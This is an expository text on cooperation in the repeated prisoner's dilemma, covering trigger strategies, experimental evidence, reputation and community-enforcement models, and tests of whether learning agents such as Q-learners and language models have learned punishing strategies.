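Two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, but their threats are not credible. Suppose Ben has just defected on Ann. In the next round he will copy her last move and cooperate, while tit-for-tat requires her to defect. If she does, they alternate and she gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). If she cooperates instead, they go back to mutual cooperation and she gets 3/(1 − δ), which equals 3(1 + δ)/(1 − δ²). She is willing to retaliate only if 5 ≥ 3(1 + δ), so δ can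 be at most 2/3.

An unprovoked defection would start the same alternation and earn her the same 5, 0, 5, 0, so she refrains only if δ is at least 2/3. Both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3.

Even at that value, tit-for-tat fails after other histories. When both players have defected, it requires them to defect forever. Ann could instead cooperate once and get 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which she prefers if δ is above 1/4. When only Ann has defected, she is supposed to cooperate while Ben retaliates, and she does so only if δ is at least 1/4. With general payoffs, all four conditions can hold together only if T − R = P − S, and then only at a single value of δ. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a pair of tit-for-tat players as generically not subgame-perfect.

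### How much punishment is enough?

Win-stay, lose-shift can be subgame-perfect. Suppose both players cooperated in the last round. If Ann defects now and then returns to her strategy, she gets T in this round and P in the next, and after that both cooperate again. If she cooperates, she gets R in both rounds. Cooperating is at least as good if R + δR ≥ T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The same condition applies after mutual defection, since both players are again supposed to cooperate. After a one-sided defection, both are supposed to defect, and neither can gain by cooperating instead, because they would lose a point now and delay the return to cooperation.

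With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives 2/2 = 1. A player who defects gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in the next, so one round of punishment is too weak at any δ below 1. Two rounds are enough if 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, which holds from about 0.62. Three rounds lower the threshold to about 0.54, and grim trigger's endless punishment lowers it to 0.5. But each extra round also takes another 2 points from each player whenever someone defects by mistake.

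A single round of punishment can deter defection if mutual defection is bad enough, as in Abreu's stick-and-carrot punishments. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating with a defector. A player then loses 3 points in the punishment round instead of 2, and win-stay, lose-shift is subgame-perfect when the discount factor δ is at least 2/3.

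### The risk of cooperating first

Both conditions assume that Ann knows Ben's strategy. If she doesn't, cooperating in the first round is risky. To measure this risk, economists reduce the game to two strategies, grim trigger and "always defect".

Suppose Ann thinks that Ben plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If he plays grim trigger, she does better by playing it too, and her advantage over always defecting is

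A = R/(1 − δ) − [T + δP/(1 − δ)] = (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T.

If he always defects, grim trigger costs her B = P − S, because she cooperates once for nothing and then defects as well. The two strategies pay the same when pA = (1 − p)B, so

p = B/(A + B).

This value is the size of the basin of attraction of "always defect". If Ann's estimate of p is below it, she should defect from the start. When A is zero or negative, grim trigger never gives a higher payoff than "always defect", and the size is defined as 1.

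| δ | A | B | Size of the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

At δ = 0.5, cooperation is barely an equilibrium, and Ann would try it only if she were certain that Ben plays grim trigger. At δ = 0.75, a one-in-five chance that he does is enough. Cooperation is called risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy, which here requires δ above 0.6.

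The sucker's payoff, S, affects the size of always defect's basin of attraction, although it does not enter grim trigger's equilibrium condition. At δ = 0.75, lowering S from 0 to −15 leaves the equilibrium threshold for δ at 0.5 but expands the basin from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to winning two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), 14 game theorists submitted strategies to the first tournament, which used matches of fixed length. The second had a continuation probability of 0.99654 and drew 62 entries, some from people who had seen it announced in magazines for users of small computers.

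The result was striking because a tit-for-tat player can never outscore its partner within a match. It wins by getting many different partners to cooperate while limiting its losses to hostile ones. Axelrod showed that such a short rule could do well against strategies that specialists had carefully designed.

But the ranking depended on which programs entered, and the programs made no errors in carrying out their moves, so the results could not show tit-for-tat's weakness under error. The second tournament was also unusually favorable to cooperation. Its continuation probability implied an expected length of 289 rounds per match, and with the usual payoffs the basin of attraction of "always defect" was about 0.002, so opening with cooperation risked almost nothing. Dal Bó and Fréchette also point out that tournaments identify strategies that perform well, which need not be the ones people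 use.

### When do people learn to cooperate?

For a long time, experiments suggested that people hardly respond to the chance that a game will continue. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a single match per treatment against a programmed opponent. Raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Later experimenters let people play many matches, and the effect grew.

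For *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) recruited 266 New York University undergraduates for 18 sessions. Each person played 23 to 77 matches, and the computer drew a new partner at random for each one. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48, and each match continued after every round with probability 0.5 or 0.75. The last two columns give the share of people who cooperated in the first round of a match.

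| δ | R | Lowest δ for cooperation | Basin of "always defect" | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In their first match, people cooperated about as often at δ = 0.5 with R = 40 as in the most favourable treatment, but the treatments diverged with experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% early on to about 6% after more than a hundred rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%, though it declined in three of the nine sessions.

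The survey finds the same pattern in 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. By the seventh match, 56% of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk dominant, and 16% where it was not. Cooperation was very low in a treatment equivalent to the example above with S = −15 and δ = 0.75, although it could be an equilibrium there. So the possibility of a cooperative equilibrium appears to be necessary, but far from sufficient, for experienced people to cooperate. Risk dominance predicts cooperation better, but cooperation rates are high only when the basin of attraction of "always defect" is small.

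People also learn from their previous partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that someone whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to do so in the next match, usually with someone else. A previous match of 15 rounds instead of 5 adds another 6 points. Both effects make sense if people are estimating whether trying to cooperate is worthwhile. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* finds that people who used different strategies also reported different expectations of their partners, and that most chose a strategy that made sense given those expectations. These differences persisted, which helps to explain why a group can play for a long time without settling on one equilibrium.

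Experience also matters for the effect of a known last round. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared random-length and fixed-length matches with the same average length, and people cooperated more when the end was random. The survey cites a public-good experiment that found no such difference in the overall level of contributions. But cooperation reliably collapses at the end of fixed-length matches, and there is no comparable drop in matches with a random end.

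People could also cooperate out of kindness. To separate this from strategic motives, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let people choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. People cooperated more if the match might go on, and few returned a partner's cooperation in a round they knew to be the last. In the survey, generosity towards a stranger in a separate task predicted who cooperated only in games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Most of the cooperation in these experiments thus seems intended to influence the partner's future behaviour.

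### Which strategies do people use?

Strategies are hard to infer from moves. If two people cooperate throughout a match, nobody sees what either would have done after a defection, so grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same. Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced a statistical method in their 2011 experiment that many others have since used. The researcher lists candidate strategies, assumes that each person keeps to one of them with occasional errors, and finds the mixture that makes the observed moves most likely. In the 2011 experiment, "always defect" and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of play in the later matches. The method can mislead if the list leaves out a popular strategy, because it then attributes that strategy's share to a similar one on the list.

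Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked people for their strategies directly. "Always defect", tit-for-tat and grim trigger again made up the majority, and the statistical method recovered the chosen strategies fairly well from moves alone. The survey gives these percentages from an earlier version of the study, which used the same T, P and S as the 2011 experiment:

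| R | δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 53 | 6 | 5 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 14 | 17 | 39 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 22 | 6 | 25 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 25 | 36 | 19 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12 | 35 | 30 |

Many people choose strategies that punish defection, and more of them do so when cooperation is worth more. Tit-for-tat is about as popular as grim trigger, so people pay less attention to whether the punishment is credible. Theory supports win-stay, lose-shift better, but only a small share of people ever choose it, although Kasberger and colleagues found it among Q-learners.

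### Slow to anger

People play differently when moves can go wrong by mistake. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at Harvard play matches that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they couldn't be sure whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

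Constant defection was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. With benefits of 4, 5 and 8, they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59%. Strategic risk predicts cooperation less well here than in games without errors. Tit-for-tat becomes risk dominant over "always defect" only when the benefit rises from 4 to 5, but cooperation rose most between 3 and 4.

Fudenberg and colleagues also ran the most favourable treatment, with a benefit of 8, at lower error rates to see how errors affected play. They counted players as lenient if they cooperated right after their partner's first defection, and as forgiving if they returned to cooperation after punishing.

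| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many participants explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. If one move in eight goes wrong, a first defection is weak evidence of bad intent, and a second in a row is much stronger evidence. A memory-one strategy, which looks back only one round, responds to both in the same way. In the noisy games, about two thirds of players used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with 28% in games without errors. The most common cooperative ones waited for two or three defections in a row and then either punished briefly or defected forever. Random forgiveness, as in generous tit-for-tat, explained only a minority of the leniency.

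The estimates gave no weight to win-stay, lose-shift, even at a benefit of 8, where it is an equilibrium despite the errors. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it odd to resume cooperating right after both sides defected. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

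The lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats, in which a player defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, was not an equilibrium in any treatment. A partner can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which is never punished. A lenient version of grim trigger, in which players defect forever after two consecutive rounds in which anybody has defected, was an equilibrium when the benefit was 8. Without errors, a player could defect once against it without being punished. With errors, a deliberate defection could be followed by an accidental one in the next round, which would end cooperation for good, and that risk outweighs the gain.

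In games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the cooperative strategies earned more than the uncooperative ones. Yet at an error rate of 1/8, between 14% and 23% of players in these games always defected, which is the best reply only if a player expects most others to do the same.

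## How does reputation sustain cooperation?

Whether Ann should start by cooperating depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to play grim trigger. That estimate is Ben's reputation in the sense of what others believe about his type. A reputation can also be a record of past conduct that later partners can see, such as a seller's ratings. Beliefs about type can lead a player to imitate a type other than its own, and records let people who may never meet again respond to one another's offences.

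### A small doubt about the opponent

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a match of known length, but only if each player is certain that the other is rational. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) relaxed this assumption slightly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose Ann and Ben play 100 rounds for the usual payoffs, without discounting. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann can only play tit-for-tat and a 90% chance that she is rational. Ann knows which is true.

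Kreps and colleagues look for sequential equilibria, which extend the idea of subgame perfection to games with hidden information. At every point, each player must do what is best from there on, given beliefs that it updates from what it has seen. Their argument, with this example's numbers, runs as follows:

1. Once both players know for certain that Ann is rational, and know that they both know it, backward induction applies and they defect for the rest of the match.
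2. A tit-for-tat player never defects right after its partner has cooperated. If Ann does so, she gives herself away. She gets at most 5 in that round, which is 4 more than mutual defection pays, and 1 in every later round.
3. Ben can cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. If she is a tit-for-tat player, this earns him 2 points a round more than mutual defection. If she is rational, it costs him at most 1 point in total. With n rounds left, the plan is therefore worth at least 0.2n − 1 points more than mutual defection, and no equilibrium can give him less.
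4. If Ann plays tit-for-tat, her total never falls more than 5 points behind Ben's. Allowing for this and for a bad start, she can count on at least 0.2(n − 1) − 7 points more than mutual defection would pay.

Suppose Ben has just cooperated and n rounds remain. Defecting gains Ann at most 4 points over mutual defection. Cooperating costs her at most 1 point in this round and leaves her with at least 0.2(n − 2) − 7 from the next round on. She cooperates if 0.2(n − 2) − 8 > 4, that is, whenever more than 62 rounds remain. If Ben has just defected, she defects too, because cooperating would also reveal that she is not a tit-for-tat player. Early in the match, a rational Ann therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Ben learns nothing about her type.

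Ben might still defect now and then, but each defection lowers his payoff. With these numbers, the proof shows that at most 330 rounds can include a defection by either player, however long the match is. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would make one of them better off without making the other worse off, nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, so they cooperate for at least the first 37 rounds of a 100-round match. If the chance of tit-for-tat is 1%, the figure rises from 63 to 603 rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

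Both players follow trigger strategies here. Ann plays tit-for-tat, and if she defects unprovoked, Ben defects for the rest of the game, as in grim trigger. But he needs no separate plan to punish her, because her defection shows him that she is rational and backward induction applies from then on.

Cooperation can survive even when Ben knows that Ann is rational, if she is not sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat hoping to deceive him, and he acts as if she has succeeded because he benefits too. Kreps and colleagues extend this to longer chains of uncertainty about what the other knows. Cooperation survives until near the end of the game unless Ann's rationality is common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

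What players suspect about each other matters more than how strongly they suspect it. If Ben suspects only that Ann enjoys mutual cooperation more than exploiting him, and she has no such suspicion about him, constant defection remains the only equilibrium. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation until the last few rounds becomes possible, but so does an equilibrium without cooperation. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, reports Fudenberg and Maskin's (1986) result that a small probability of a suitably chosen type of player can support almost any average payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. A theorist therefore has to know which unusual types the players have in mind to predict what they will do. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat version on people and concluded that it appears to predict their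 play well.

### A patient seller and her customers

Reputation gives a sharper prediction when one long-lived player meets a series of partners who each play once. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, uses a game between a seller and a buyer, with the seller's payoff listed first:

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller always gains 1 point by choosing low effort, and trusting makes sense for a buyer only if high effort is at least as likely as low effort. The only equilibrium in a single round is therefore low effort and no trust. If everyone knows the seller is rational, repeating this outcome forever is also an equilibrium, however patient she is.

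Suppose instead that each buyer sees how the seller treated all the earlier ones, and that the first buyer gives a 1% chance to her being a committed type who always makes high effort. A rational seller can imitate that type. Whenever she makes high effort, Bayes' rule changes her reputation to

new reputation = old reputation / probability that the buyer gave to high effort.

A buyer withholds trust only if she thinks the probability of high effort is one half or less. If the seller makes high effort anyway, his reputation, which is the probability buyers assign to his always making high effort, at least doubles. A reputation that starts at 1% can double only six times, to 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. So if the seller always makes high effort, at most six buyers can refuse to trust him, however many rounds follow and whatever else buyers believe about him.

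In the worst case the refusals come first, so she gets −1 in each of the first six rounds and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶ − 1. This is 0.06 at δ = 0.9, 0.88 at δ = 0.99 and 0.99 at δ = 0.999. Even with a much smaller initial reputation of one in a million, at most 19 buyers refuse.

Since the seller could always follow this plan, no Nash equilibrium can give her less. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, stated the general result, which replaces high effort with whatever action the long-lived player would most like to be committed to. The folk theorem leaves a patient player's payoff almost undetermined, but here her partners' tiny doubt about her type guarantees her a minimum payoff, which rises with her patience. The result does not imply that she makes high effort in every round, because she may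 have an even better plan. The buyers only have to expect high effort from her and, as Wolitzky notes, need not believe that she is the committed type.

A buyer who withholds trust does so to protect herself from the low effort she expects. She isn't following a trigger strategy, since she won't be there to benefit if the seller behaves better later. The threat to the seller comes entirely from future buyers' expectations.

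For the same reason, this kind of reputation cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A partner who plays only once defects whatever he expects Ann to do, so a reputation for cooperating would give her a payoff of 0 in every round. Cooperation arises in Kreps and colleagues' model because Ben also plays the next round and the type that Ann imitates answers defection with defection.

However often Ann has behaved well, a long-lived partner, Ben, may suspect that she will do so only until he starts to trust her. Her good behaviour cannot rule this out, because he has not yet trusted her. Wolitzky reports an extreme example by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas (1997). Two equally patient players each get a payoff of 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to that action. Even though they want the same thing, in some equilibria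 both average close to 0.

### Reputations that wear away

Buyers rarely see a seller's effort directly. Suppose they see only a review, which is good with probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.5 after low effort. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that a rational seller then cannot keep her reputation forever, because in every Nash equilibrium the buyers' belief that she is committed to high effort converges to zero. The theorem requires that either review can follow either level of effort, that buyers could distinguish the two levels given enough reviews, and that high effort and the buyers' best response to it are not an equilibrium of the stage game.

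The reason is easiest to see if behaviour depends only on the seller's current reputation. Suppose in some round the buyers were sure that even a rational seller would choose high effort. They would expect the same reviews from both types, so no review could change their opinion of her. Her effort would then have no effect on her future, so she would choose low effort. A rational seller must therefore choose low effort with some probability in every round. As a result, the two types produce different reviews on average, and after enough reviews the buyers can tell which type she is.

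A single lapse does an established seller very little harm. If buyers are 99% sure that she is committed, one bad review lowers this to about 95%, even if they expect a rational seller never to make an effort. They still trust her, and she has gained a point by lapsing. She faces the same temptation whenever her reputation is high, and the lapses add up.

This is consistent with the payoff guarantee, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1992) extended to noisy observation. The guarantee concerns the seller's average payoff from the start of the game, and at δ = 0.99 that average depends mostly on the first few hundred rounds. Cripps and colleagues hold δ fixed and study much later rounds, when buyers may get no benefit from the reputation that helped earlier ones.

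A reputation can last if buyers see effort directly, because one round of low effort proves that the seller is not committed, and buyers can respond by never trusting her again. This is grim trigger with a series of buyers in place of one partner. Noise weakens it because a bad review no longer proves that the seller is not committed.

Wolitzky describes two ways in which reputations can also survive noise or keep coming back. In the first, the seller's type has a small chance of changing each round, as when a business gets a new owner, so buyers never become certain about her. In the second, buyers have limited memory. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2014), buyers see only the recent past, and their trust grows with the time since the seller last exploited somebody. Once her visible record is clean, she exploits the next buyer and starts rebuilding her reputation, and this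 cycle repeats endlessly.

### Contagion among strangers

Suppose Ann meets a random member of a community in every round, recognises nobody and has no records to consult. She can't direct a punishment at whoever wronged her, but *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even so. Everyone plays grim trigger against the whole community, cooperating until a defection occurs in one of their own matches and defecting against everyone from then on. Defection spreads from match to match until it reaches the person who started it.

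In a community of four, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan, with the usual payoffs, suppose Ann defects on Ben in the first round. She has a one-in-three chance of meeting him again in the second, in which case nobody else is infected in that round. Otherwise one of them infects Carla and the other infects Dan, and everybody defects from the next round on. Ann gets 5 from Ben and another 5 from the person she infects. Constant cooperation is at least as good for her if 2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0, so δ has to be at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 when partners are fixed.

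The harder question is whether Ben would pass the infection on. With the usual payoffs and only four people, he would. But suppose the temptation is much weaker, with T = 3.2 and S = 0.8. In the second round, defecting earns Ben 0.2 points more than cooperating, whoever he meets. It may also destroy something valuable. If he meets Carla and cooperates, she remains uninfected. There is then a one-in-three chance that he meets her again in the third round, when he can defect on her and get 3.2 instead of 1. He meets an uninfected partner in the second round with probability 2/3, so holding back is worth

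2/3 × 1/3 × 2.2 × δ ≈ 0.49δ.

This is more than 0.2 whenever δ is above 0.41. The threat deters Ann from starting the infection if δ is at least 0.21, so it works only when δ is between 0.21 and 0.41. More patient players would rather keep the community healthy for a little longer than punish. Pei explains that Kandori avoids this problem by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector suffers a large loss. This deters infected players from cooperating, but in a large community the loss has to be implausibly large.

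Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all forgive and cooperate again. In the example, if δ is 0.9 and the chance of forgiveness after each round is two thirds, punishment continues with probability 1/3. The next round of punishment then has a weight of 0.9/3 = 0.3, which is inside the range where the threat works.

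Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. The players can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 as another, and so on, for ten separate games in all. Someone who defects in round 1 faces no retaliation until round 11. Within each game, the weight of the next round is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is again in the right range.

Under Kandori's rule, one mistake eventually ends cooperation for everybody. With amnesties, cooperation survives if mistakes are rare and independent. It is less secure if some people always defect, because a player who believes there are many such people may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty. Contagion also depends on the game. Pei observes that a buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next.

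Contagion also fails when the community is large relative to the players' patience, because defection takes too long to spread back to the offender. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, note that players who know only what happened in their own matches cannot sustain cooperation at all in such communities, so they need some information about their current partner.

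### Why a record of defections may not be enough

Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when Carla cooperates with Ann because Ann cooperated with Ben. In direct reciprocity, people respond only to what a partner did to them. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1998) studied a simple form of indirect reciprocity called image scoring. A person's image improves when they help somebody, and at least some people help only those whose image is good.

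Clark and colleagues call such a record first-order because it depends only on what its owner did. These records cause a problem when someone has to punish. Suppose Ben has a bad record and the community's rule requires Ann to defect on him.

1. Ann defects on Ben, as the rule requires.
2. Her own record now shows a defection.
3. Carla meets Ann next. She sees the defection but not what Ben did, so she cannot tell punishment from an offence.
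4. If Carla defects on Ann, Carla's record suffers too. If she overlooks the defection, she has to overlook unprovoked ones as well.

Suppose Ann is playing Ben, who has a bad record. Let V be the future value to her of adding a cooperation to her own record instead of a defection. First-order records show players' past actions but not their partners' records, so V is the same whoever she is playing. When her partner cooperates, she gives up 2 points by cooperating, because she gets 3 instead of 5. V must therefore exceed 2 to make her cooperate with partners in good standing. If Ben defects, she gives up only 1 point by cooperating, because she gets 0 instead of 1, so the same V makes her cooperate with him too. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes a bad record, so a good one has no value and V falls to 0.

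Image-scoring models usually assume that helping costs the same whoever receives the help. People will then help some partners and refuse others only if V exactly equals that cost. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, object that this leaves people indifferent between helping and refusing. They have no positive reason to discriminate, and even a tiny change in costs or rewards can stop them from doing so.

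First-order records can work if a person gives up more by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator. If V lies between these two amounts, people cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much more dangerous for an animal that does it alone.

They propose tolerant grim trigger for such games. Each player's record counts their defections, including cooperative moves misrecorded as defections, and becomes permanently bad when the count reaches a limit K. Two players cooperate if both have good records and defect otherwise. If K were low, occasional errors would eventually give almost every long-lived player a bad record, but a very high K would let newcomers defect many times before being punished.

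Even a well-chosen limit leaves many people with bad records, because punishing others uses up a player's own allowance. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, rescaled to R = 3 and P = 1, the other payoffs are T = 4 and S = −4. Let μ be the share of people with good records, and consider a player who is one defection away from a bad one. If lives are long and errors rare, the player can expect to meet μ/(1 − μ) good partners before the next bad one, and gets 2 points more from each than a player with a bad record would. On meeting a bad partner, the player is supposed to defect and lose that advantage. Cooperating would preserve it at a cost of 5 points. The player therefore punishes only if

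2μ/(1 − μ) ≤ 5,

so μ can be at most 5/7, or about 71%. If more people had good records, a good record would be too valuable to sacrifice.

Clark and colleagues prove that tolerant grim trigger can reach this limit and that no other trigger strategy based on first-order records can exceed it. In general, such strategies can support some cooperation only if

(T − R)/(R − P) < (P − S)/(R − S).

In the example, the condition holds because 0.5 < 0.71. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would require 1 < 0.33, so these strategies fail in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

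Looking beyond trigger strategies, Clark and colleagues find that first-order records can support nearly full cooperation in some games. In the harshest of these, some players must have "supercooperator" records, which call for them to cooperate even when their partners defect. This keeps too many players from ending up with permanently bad records. But with the usual payoffs, cooperation is impossible under two requirements. Every player must strictly prefer to follow the rule, and two partners may not settle on an outcome when another equilibrium of their match is better for both. Satoru Takahashi (2010) had found efficient equilibria under more permissive conditions. Players in his model see everything their partner has ever done, and the model does not have to maintain a stable mix of good and bad records in a changing population.

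### What second-order information repairs

A second-order record also takes into account what the partner did in the same match. This is enough to tell a punishment from an offence. Here is how a simple rule might treat a player who starts the round in good standing:

| Player's move | Partner's move | First-order record | Second-order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Good | Good |
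| Defects | Cooperates | Bad | Bad |
| Defects | Defects | Bad | Good |
| Cooperates | Defects | Good | Good |

When Ann meets Ben, who is in bad standing, both are supposed to defect. Carla later sees that Ann defected on somebody who was also defecting, and cooperates with her, so Ann no longer loses her good standing by punishing Ben. If she cooperated with him, she would lose 1 point and gain nothing, so she prefers to punish. If she defected on a cooperating partner, she would gain 2 points but lose her good standing, which deters her if she is patient enough. The two decisions no longer depend on the same V, and the rule can work with the usual payoffs.

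Clark and colleagues prove that second-order records can support any action that yields more than the pure-strategy minmax payoff when everyone takes it, provided that players live long and errors are rare. The prospect of returning to good standing gives players in bad standing a reason to accept their punishment. This is a trigger strategy, similar to Fudenberg and Maskin's three-phase punishment but with the whole community as the punisher.

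Biologists had already addressed the problem of justified defection with models of standing, in which refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't harm a person's own standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa (2004) compared many such rules and identified eight, now known as the leading eight, that maintain cooperation and resist invasion by other behaviour.

Standing gives people a strict reason to discriminate, but it requires a lot of information. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Ben, Carla must know Ben's standing. That depends on how he treated Dan and on Dan's standing at the time, and so on back through the community's history. Clark and colleagues doubt that people can obtain all this without a central record-keeper or a visible mark on offenders. Second-order records avoid the regress because, among players who follow the rule, Carla can infer Ben's standing from his own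 move. He would have cooperated with Ann if both had been in good standing.

Real rating systems differ in the same way. According to Clark and colleagues, eBay shows users how a trader has behaved but not how that trader's past partners behaved, while Airbnb users can also look up the feedback that a person's partners left about others. But ratings can be wrong. Fudenberg argues in *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* that earlier models cannot show how well such arrangements compare with a fixed partnership when errors are common.

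Constant defection is still an equilibrium in the model with simple records, as it is between fixed partners. Clark and colleagues show that a cooperative community can withstand small groups who use a different limit K, but they don't establish how a community of defectors would become cooperative. They suggest that random changes in behaviour might start the process.

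## How can we tell whether an agent has learned a trigger strategy?

Suppose two programs have played the repeated prisoner's dilemma until they settled into cooperating in every round. At least three kinds of pair would behave this way.

| Pair | Payoff per round | If one player defects once |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 3 each | The other goes on cooperating |
| Grim-trigger players | 3 each | The other defects forever |
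| Learners that stopped trying defection early on | 3 each | Nobody knows, because neither has tried it lately |

A Q-learner ends up in the last row if its partner was defecting a lot when the learner last tried defecting. Its estimate of the value of defection was low then and has stayed low because it has not defected since. The cooperation rate is 100% in all three pairs, but only the grim-trigger pair certainly has a working threat.

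### Three claims about a threat

To say that an agent has learned a trigger strategy can mean up to three things:

1. The agent responds to a deviation by its partner.
2. The response makes deviating unprofitable, so no plan that includes defection earns the partner more than cooperating.
3. Carrying out the response is itself optimal, so the agent could not gain by letting the defection pass.

An agent can satisfy one of these conditions without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The example below uses an invented agent that remembers only the last round. Ann and Ben are now two copies of this agent that have stopped learning, and δ is 0.8.

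| Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only this agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | C | C |

### Reading the response table

The most direct test is to look up the agent's move in each situation. The agent here plays Forgiver, which satisfies the first claim because it defects after its partner has defected. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) write the table of these moves as four letters, in this case CDCC. Only 16 such tables exist, which makes 256 pairs, so the researchers could check every pair for equilibrium. With fifteen possible prices instead of two moves, the number of pairs has 530 digits.

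A language model has no such table to inspect. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They inferred a memory-one strategy from each model's answers and calculated whether it was a Nash equilibrium. However, even 50 identical answers are compatible with a true cooperation rate of about 94%, and two copies of a model cooperating at that rate would first see a defection after about nine rounds on average. A model may also answer differently when it sees a whole match instead of a single round.

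A table can also contain moves that the agent never had reason to learn. In four of the 16 possible tables, the agent cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after being exploited, so a table filled in at random has a one-in-four chance of looking retaliatory.

### Forcing a defection

In a forced-deviation test, the researcher makes Ann defect for one round and then lets it follow its table again. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, describe a careful version for agents whose moves are partly random. They copy a running game, force the deviation in one copy and give both copies the same random numbers. They also compare copies with no forced move, to see how far the two diverge by chance, and run the test on agents known to punish, to check that it detects the punishment.

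In the example, Ann gets 5 in the forced round. Ben then defects while Ann cooperates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Ann's payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on have a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.64) = 13.89, compared with 15 for constant cooperation, so a single defection lowers her total by 1.11. But the result depends on how long the researcher watches. Compared with constant cooperation, Ann is 0.88 ahead after three rounds and 0.66 behind after four.

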